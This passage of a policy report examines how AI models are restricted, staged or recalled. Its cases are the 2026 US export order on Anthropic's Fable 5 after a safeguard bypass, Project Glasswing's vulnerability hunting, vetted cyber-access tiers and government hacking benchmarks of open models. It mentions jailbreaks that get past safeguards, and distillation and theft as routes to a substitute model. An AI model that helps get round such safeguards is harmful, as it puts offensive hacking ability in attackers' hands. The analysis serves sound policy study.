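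Anthropic also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because every model has them. The administration's position was less sweeping. An official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same threat because they fell short of the level Mythos had set, and that any model at that level would have to go through the government. This policy would have covered each company's next big release but not existing products.

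Officials had reason for concern beyond the particular flaws in Amazon's report. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, and Anthropic had said that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and researchers had got past part of these safeguards within days. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reported that Amazon's findings convinced officials that more serious jailbreaks were coming soon. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

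The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also criticized the company. It argued in its newsletter, *AISN #75*, that if the safeguards were easy to get past, Fable 5 could pose a risk large enough that one would expect a government to step in.

The main question is whether a small bypass is good evidence that a large one is near. It is some evidence, but later findings mostly favour Anthropic. The company reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had also tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

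Many security professionals thought the order did more harm than the bypass. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse it, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that defenders were losing their best tools while China's models were improving quickly. Their case about the bypass was stronger than their claim that Anthropic's Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. That claim is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic said about Mythos 5. Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks on which Britain's institute tests hacking ability.

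Even people who favour export controls on AI found the order strange because it treated allies like adversaries. According to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation pointed out that the order stopped Anthropic's British and Canadian employees from doing research.

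Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk. An unnamed source told Axios that the choice of Moussouris as a reviewer had worsened tensions, because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams would probably have looked for a response between doing nothing and shutting the model down. Anthropic could have paused Fable 5 for a few days while it trained the new classifier, or sent all requests about repairing code to Opus 4.8 in the meantime. Either step would have embarrassed the company and lost it some customers, but it ended up doing roughly the second after 18 days of controls.

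### The legal basis for the order

The Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. Lawyers writing for Just Security said this power probably comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and noted that the department has often used such letters to limit sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The government did not publish its letter to Anthropic or its reasons at the time.

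The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports for military-intelligence purposes. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog finds the regulation a poor fit because it concerns users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the order covered nearly all foreigners. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The first ground looks stronger. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

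It is harder to say whether an export happens with a hosted model, because the user sends a request to a server and gets an answer, and the weights never move. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of export law, extending it from transfers of technology to the mere use of a model. Anthropic complied and the controls ended in under three weeks, so the theory went largely untested.

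The process was quick because it involved few people. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review, S&P Global (2026) reported. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, criticised the administration's "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He added that the same bureau was letting companies sell advanced AI chips to China in exchange for a share of the proceeds.

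The government can also restrict a model without a formal order. In late June, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. A person familiar with the Anthropic order told Axios that the order amounted to a licensing regime, because companies would no longer risk crossing the White House.

### What the EU's AI Act allows

European politicians concluded from June's events that Washington could switch off tools their countries depended on. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union has also had the power to take models off its own market. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

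The Act calls this a "request", but a provider that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If, during those talks, the provider of one of the riskiest models offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Anthropic's settlement with the Commerce Department followed much the same course, but the two sides had to work out the steps as they went.

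The Commission has a lot of discretion over withdrawals and recalls. It can ask for safety measures only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern" of a risk across the EU. The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal or recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The dialogue is also optional. A careful regulator would presumably evaluate the model first anyway.

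So far the Commission has used its new powers cautiously. On August 29 it sent its first formal requests for information, including questions about how providers secure their models and monitor their use, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a journalist asked Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier whether the Act was any use in such cases. Regnier replied that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This was the first time anyone had publicly tied that power to specific incidents.

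A recall under EU product law usually means getting a product back from the people who have it, or disabling it. A developer can recall a hosted model by switching it off for European users. This is simpler than what the US order demanded because it depends on users' location. Recalling an open-weight model would leave the downloaded copies in use.

### California's "full shutdown" duty

American lawmakers have also proposed requiring developers to build in a "kill switch" to suspend or shut down a model that poses severe risks, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. California's legislature passed such a bill, Senate Bill 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

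The bill applied to models that took a very large amount of computing power and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly and to write down when it would do so. It would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, the problem that O'Brien, Ee and Williams want fallbacks to solve.

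Developers of open-weight models feared that early drafts would require them to be able to shut down copies they no longer held. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had the text amended in June 2024. In the final version, a full shutdown meant stopping a model's training, and stopping the operation of the model and its modified versions only where the developer controlled them.

This made the duty possible to meet, but the bill therefore required least of developers whose models were hardest to stop. It would have required Anthropic to be able to do what it did on June 12, 2026. A company that had published the weights of an equally capable model could have complied by switching off its own servers, while people who had downloaded the model kept using it. Newsom objected for a different reason. He argued that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost, and that smaller,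 specialised models might be just as dangerous.

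## What do staged release and access for selected users achieve?

By the time a developer shuts a model down, the public has already had access to it. Staged release and restricted access let the developer act earlier, by starting with a weaker version or a small group of users and looking for trouble while a mistake would still do fairly little harm.

Staged release and access for selected users give developers time to watch for misuse and study possible harms, which is the purpose Solaiman gives for staged release. Solaiman notes that such research usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Defenders also get time to prepare, for example by repairing software before attackers get a model that finds its weak points. Limiting access to a few hundred users also lets a developer check them one by one and cut off any who cause trouble.

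These aims partly conflict. A developer that admits only reputable companies will see little misuse, so it will learn little about what criminals would try. If it gives everyone a weak version instead, it will see how the public uses it, but the people the developer worries about most may not want it.

A head start helps defenders most when the defence lasts. With a few weeks' warning, a company can repair a flaw in its software and permanently remove it for everyone who installs the update. The women whose photographs Grok altered had no similar repair to make in advance. This difference helps to explain why the main recent examples of restricted access concern hacking.

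### GPT-2

GPT-2 could continue a text in fairly fluent prose, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and propaganda. In February 2019 it published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). In its own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI describes weighing the risks and benefits between releases as the models grew.

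By August, OpenAI had also given four research groups access to the unreleased full version of GPT-2. Cornell University studied how readily people believe the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether the model's text could still be detected after fine-tuning.

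The Cornell researchers showed people news articles by GPT-2 and real ones from the New York Times. In one group of readers, 72% judged the GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for the real ones. A person had chosen some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the result reflects human selection as well as GPT-2's writing. In a later survey, readers rated the text's credibility out of 10. OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model.

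OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to publish the full GPT-2 model. Even the total increase from the 355-million-parameter version to the full model was less than one point. OpenAI later reasoned in much the same way about gpt-oss.

Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would lead to false accusations over 50 in every 1,000 genuine articles. OpenAI published its detector to help researchers, though it acknowledged that this would also help people trying to evade detection.

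In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. This is weak evidence, because people were running GPT-2 on their own machines and OpenAI could see only what they made public. GPT-2 may also have been too unreliable to be worth misusing. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models improved.

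Because OpenAI published the weights at each step, it could stop the release but not reverse it. It wrote in August that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings might change its plan to publish the full model. If it had withheld the full model, the three smaller versions would have stayed in circulation. Others could also build something similar to the full model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give others a complete example of a staged release.

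The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington followed OpenAI's example with GPT-2 and held back the larger versions of their text generator, Grover. Oren Etzioni, who ran the institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Clark's defence seems partly right. The GPT-2 release was useful practice, but we could learn very little from it about whether a delay prevents harm, since there would probably have been little harm with or without the delay.

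### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it gave only selected defenders access to the model (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

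The partners were to use the model to search their own code for flaws and simulate attacks to test their defences. They agreed to share what they learned with each other as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days. The partners reached the model through Anthropic or a cloud company, so none of them had a copy of its weights.

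Some partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. The model had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that much other software uses to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers of both programs fixed the flaws before Anthropic described them.

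On June 2 Anthropic opened the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company sought organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* names Samsung, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among the reported participants.

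### What the partners found

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, which was Anthropic's best public model when the company announced Mythos Preview. Mozilla's result is probably the strongest of these because it counts fixes that reached users.

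Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed that 1,587 (about nine in ten) were real and that 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. The model had therefore overestimated the severity of roughly three in ten of the real flaws.

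Far fewer flaws had been fixed. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Anthropic said that many reports were recent and that it had probably not counted every fix, but it also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. Many are volunteers, and maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw. Some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

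The number of reports has since grown much faster than the number of repairs. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its models find in open-source software. On November 2 it gave these figures, which include findings by Claude models other than Mythos Preview:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
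| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without outside review, in some cases because maintainers asked for everything at once. The 94% confirmation rate applies only to findings that an outside firm had reviewed.

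### Are the results disappointing?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier criticized the May results because so few flaws had been patched and Anthropic would not release the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, which is hard to reconcile with Mythos's results in the British institute's hacking tests.

Anthropic had a reasonable justification for withholding details. By convention, researchers wait 90 days after finding a flaw before they describe it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users can update their software. In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a fingerprint of each finding. Outsiders can use it later to check that Anthropic hasn't changed the details, but it doesn't show whether the flaw matters.

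In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, compared with 629 repairs on the dashboard. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws, while the ledger showed 15 more fixes. It also showed more than 1,600 duplicates. Garrity suspects that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. The September count had only two duplicates, so part of the increase in duplicates probably reflects a change in record-keeping.

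The gap between 217 and 629 is harder to explain. The dashboard includes repairs that maintainers made without replying to Anthropic, and these may appear later in the ledger. Garrity's search found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, which suggests the ledger understates the programme's results. But even the higher count of repairs is small compared with the number of reports.

As far as VulnCheck could tell, attackers had exploited only two of those 442 flaws. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the number could also be low because defenders found the flaws first, so it is weak evidence for either explanation. Garrity also compares Anthropic's flaws with all those published in 2026 and puts their share at about 0.5%, which probably leaves out many that partners fixed in their own products without crediting Anthropic.

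The burden on maintainers is a more serious objection. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). In a batch of 34 reports, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine were still awaiting a verdict. One project can't represent all 680, but each false report takes up its maintainer's time. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that maintainers can run themselves, which gives them more control, but they have to sort out the results.

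Money may help a little. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, described $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers deal with the flood of reports. The Linux Foundation announced the grants in March, and several AI companies funded them. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund, but it provides credits for using Claude. Those credits can be used to produce more patches, which someone still has to read.

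The head start seems to have most helped organisations that own their code and employ people to fix it. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already public, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Anthropic's Claude Security tool. Anthropic explained that these companies were fixing their own software, whereas open-source fixes have to go through volunteers. This count and the open-source count cover flaws of different severity. Still, they suggest that many defenders lacked staff rather than a stronger model, and that early access to Mythos Preview would not have solved that.

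### From selected partners to the public

In its June 2 announcement, Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of, including itself, had yet built safeguards good enough to release a model like Mythos publicly. A week later, it publicly released Fable 5, which had Mythos-level abilities.

Anthropic had asked for safeguards that were both strong and precise, so the timing is less inconsistent than it looks. The wide safety margin of Fable 5's safeguards made them strong but less precise. Anthropic had also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first, so it was staging the release of the safeguards as well as the model.

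Anthropic could not learn much about how the public would attack those safeguards from its months with selected partners, because the partners had no reason to get past them. Amazon reported its bypass two days after the public release. A small trusted group is good at finding flaws in its own software, but it does not represent the wider public well.

Fable 5 gave the public most of the model's abilities, but defenders still needed another way to do the work it blocked. In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5 through tools that return only a particular kind of result (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Claude Security customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code for flaws and suggest repairs, but they cannot ask it to write an attack.

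This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because a list of flaws can also help an attacker, as with Amazon's "repair" requests. The tool is meant for code the customer owns, so its safety depends partly on how well Anthropic can check ownership. That is harder with open-source software, because anyone can have a copy of the code.

In October Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted access with three, and moved the Glasswing partners into the highest. The conditions come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

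| Level | Main uses | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, studying malicious software, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, including writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
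| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations, reviewed together with the US government | 25 | None |

All three levels include Mythos models, with fewer blocks at the higher levels. Anthropic still prohibits some uses for everyone, such as extortion and physical damage. Individuals must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A company applying for Red Team Access needs evidence that it does red-team work, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published flaw.

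Identity checks can confirm who an applicant is, but not what they intend. The programme therefore also relies on monitoring, and most users must let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations must declare that they have certain security measures, such as protected logins, but the reliability of that declaration depends on the organisation.

### OpenAI's vetted access

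In spring 2026, OpenAI instead released GPT-5.5 to the public and offered verified defenders looser safeguards through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. On May 7 it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). IT Brief reported that OpenAI had trained this version to accept more security-related requests and gave it to a smaller group under stricter checks and monitoring. Verified users of the programme meet fewer blocks on approved work, but OpenAI still blocks requests that could support real harm.

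An earlier model in the programme, GPT-5.4-Cyber, was due to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, a summary of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic began with about 50 organisations, and its selection standard was much harder for an outsider to meet. By October, both companies offered the public a model with strict safeguards and gave verified users looser ones.

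It is hard to tell which approach worked better. OpenAI's approach reached small defenders sooner, while Anthropic's early list was easier to supervise. A useful comparison would need counts of the flaws each group repaired and of the approved users who misused their access.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

In June two White House offices, citing security concerns, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The government would approve access "customer by customer", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

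OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this approach was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible, The Information reported. In a memo quoted by Tom's Hardware (2026), Altman wrote that it was "not our preferred long-term model" for releases. Formal standards for such cases were still unfinished.

CAISI then tested GPT-5.6 for the government while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The government lifted the limits about two weeks after the request. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, gave July 9 as the general release date.

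An open-source maintainer needs about two weeks to repair one serious flaw, so a two-week preview can't have given defenders much of a head start. It mostly gave the government time to test the model. That may well have been worth doing, but a government could test a model without also deciding which customers may use it.

### Who counts as trusted?

Unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview through a vendor on the day Anthropic announced it. Each organisation with access adds employees, contractors and accounts that an outsider might exploit, and Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months. Hosting the model limits the damage, because an intruder who gets in this way can use the model but doesn't get a copy of it.

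The selection also left out many defenders. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Its 200 partners made up at most about one in a thousand of them.

Anthropic can reply that most organizations without access benefited indirectly. If Microsoft or the Linux developers repair a flaw, a small hospital is safer without having used Mythos. This is a good reason to begin with widely used software. But the hospital has to install the update, and nobody with access was looking for flaws in software the hospital had built for itself.

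Individuals can now apply for Defense Access, which answers part of this complaint, but they still can't get Red Team Access. A researcher working alone can therefore use Claude to check whether a flaw is real, but not to develop an attack on it. A new testing firm without a recognised credential has to wait until it has been registered for a year. These rules will exclude some honest people, as any rule based on track record does.

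A company that chooses its trusted users also has its own interests. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and early access gave them a tool that their smaller rivals lacked. Partners who depend on continued access may hesitate to criticise the model in public. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* raised the same concern about auditors in 2021, and proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access.

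The companies have partly met the objection by publishing rules. OpenAI presented its identity checks as a way to avoid arbitrary gatekeeping, and Anthropic's October conditions are far more specific than its April description of its partners. An applicant who knows the rules can at least tell whether the company is following them. But Anthropic still decides who meets its conditions. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

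Letting a government decide who gets access creates different problems. The June export order shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees, however trustworthy they were. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, so a European firm that wants to use it to test its own country's power grid must go through a US government review.

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might be the best way to run large security projects of this kind. Such a body could also choose who gets access, and it would have less to gain from favouring particular firms. It would need to work quickly, because a security team dealing with a break-in may not be able to wait even the two days that Anthropic now aims for.

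## How long does holding a model back delay others?

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a head start, which lasts only until attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. On hacking tasks, the best open-weight models of 2026 have matched closed models released roughly four to seven months earlier. The protection from such a delay depends on how quickly defenders use it and which attackers it holds up. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyzes both factors with a small mathematical model.

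### Five routes to a substitute

For most people, developing a similar model independently is the slowest route. Training one of the largest models costs far more than most companies can afford, though several groups replicated GPT-2 within about six months. A new model isn't always necessary. *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, from Schneier on Security, emphasises the "harness", the ordinary software that connects AI models to tools and divides up their work. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, programmers built harnesses that got similar results from weaker models. According to the essay, a company in Prague used a much smaller and cheaper model to reproduce the few hacking results that outsiders could check.

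A thief who steals a model's files gets its full abilities. Theft takes skill or inside help, so it is mainly an option for state agencies and well-funded criminals. Someone with legitimate access can also leak the files, as happened with LLaMA.

Distillation copies a model's abilities by training another model to imitate its answers. To collect those answers, the copier opens accounts with the host, often a great many, and sends large numbers of questions and tasks. Distillation takes a reasonably capable model to start with and plenty of computing power, but much less research than developing the abilities from scratch. The host can cap requests and close suspicious accounts, but it can't take back answers the copier has already collected.

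Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models, The Decoder reported. The White House said in a memorandum of April 23, 2026 that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held, and gave the hacking skills of the Chinese model GLM-5.1 as an example. A copier can only collect answers that the host's model will give. If safeguards block most hacking requests, distillation probably transfers general programming ability much better than skill at attacks.

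Buying resold access from someone with an approved account is quicker, and the buyer needs no powerful hardware. But the model stays on the host's servers, so the host may notice the misuse and can close the account.

The last route is to wait for a rival to release a comparable model. This takes no skill or dishonesty, and it is the only route whose speed outsiders can measure reasonably well. If the rival publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model.

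Commey treats these routes as running in parallel, so an attacker gets a substitute from whichever route delivers first. The faster the other routes are, the less delay blocking one of them adds. Suppose stealing a model would take two years on average and waiting for a rival's release would take five and a half months. Under Commey's assumptions, the average wait with both routes open is about four and a half months, so perfect security against theft would add only about one month.

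### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that people should judge an open release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other methods already make possible. A reviewer would first find out how much of the harm already happens without open models and how well current defences cope with it, then estimate how much worse the release would make it. Anthropic used the same reasoning in June 2026 when it argued that weaker public models could find every flaw in Amazon's report on Fable 5.

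How long withholding a model delays someone is a better question than whether the model could help them do harm, because a search engine could help too. The delay depends on the person. A state agency with its own hacking model gains little from another one, while a teenager who has never used such a tool may gain a lot. The delay also changes over time, since each new release gives people another substitute. Commey defines a substitute as a model adequate for a particular capability, because a model can replace another for one job but not for the next. A model that finds software flaws as well as Mythos Preview may still be much worse at running a whole intrusion.

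### DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion

A rival's release can quickly overtake a staged one, as happened with image generators in 2022. OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 on April 6, 2022 and let people in gradually from a waiting list. It had removed explicit pictures from the training data and at first did not let users edit photographs of realistic faces. On July 20 it began inviting a million people from the list. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion on August 22, and OpenAI dropped its waiting list on September 28.

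OpenAI's caution delayed access to a capable image generator by about four and a half months for anyone with a good home graphics card. OpenAI credited better safety filters, not competition, for its decision to open DALL·E 2 to everyone. Either way, keeping the waiting list would have achieved much less after August than before.

Stable Diffusion often followed complicated instructions less faithfully than DALL·E 2, and people had to install it or find a site that ran it. But it was much better for making fake nudes, because users could remove its filter and, within weeks of its release, teach it a particular person's face. A substitute can be worse for most purposes but better for misuse, so comparing general quality may overstate how long a restriction protects people.

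OpenAI's staged release still had some value because it kept DALL·E 2 itself from becoming a tool for abuse while the company learned how people tried to get past its filters. But OpenAI could control only when its own model was released, and its rival had no reason to follow the same schedule.

### Four to seven months behind on hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested AI models' hacking skills since 2023. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that did about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases.

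The institute used 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program or breaking badly designed encryption. The easiest suited someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, and the hardest usually needed a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched a closed model five months older. In AISI's unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

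AISI also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an intruder must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The longer lag may mean that open models are worse at sticking to a long plan than at individual tasks. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, takes it as a sign that they are worse at applying their skills to unfamiliar situations than their scores suggest. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with the developers of open models. AISI treats the result as weaker evidence because it comes from a handful of networks.

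Open models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far than the others, but that may not matter to an attacker who can make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

CAISI (2026), the American testing centre, reached a similar result. It found GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, and its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. AISI warned that it could not predict from its own estimate whether open models would soon match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

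### The joint tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on July 16 and published the weights on July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) first appeared on July 23, so for once governments had tested a powerful open-weight model before anyone could download it.

The ExploitBench test gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The most capable closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

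On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average. GLM-5.2 had completed 11, and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

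These results are preliminary. Kimi K3's overall rating rests on ExploitBench alone, because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited what the institutes could run. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and its designers had built in a path for an attacker to follow. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas the public can use those models only with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The practical gap was therefore probably smaller than the scores suggest for someone who wanted to misuse a model and had no approved access to a closed one.

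The security company Irregular ran Kimi K3 on its own machines and found it more persistent than earlier open models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it was the first open-weight model to complete any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly tested model had completed one by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so early in 2026. In harder tests that require finding new flaws in real software, Kimi K3 did not verifiably progress to a finished result.

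### GLM-5.3 and newer estimates

The next leading open model arrived within weeks. On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. It held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

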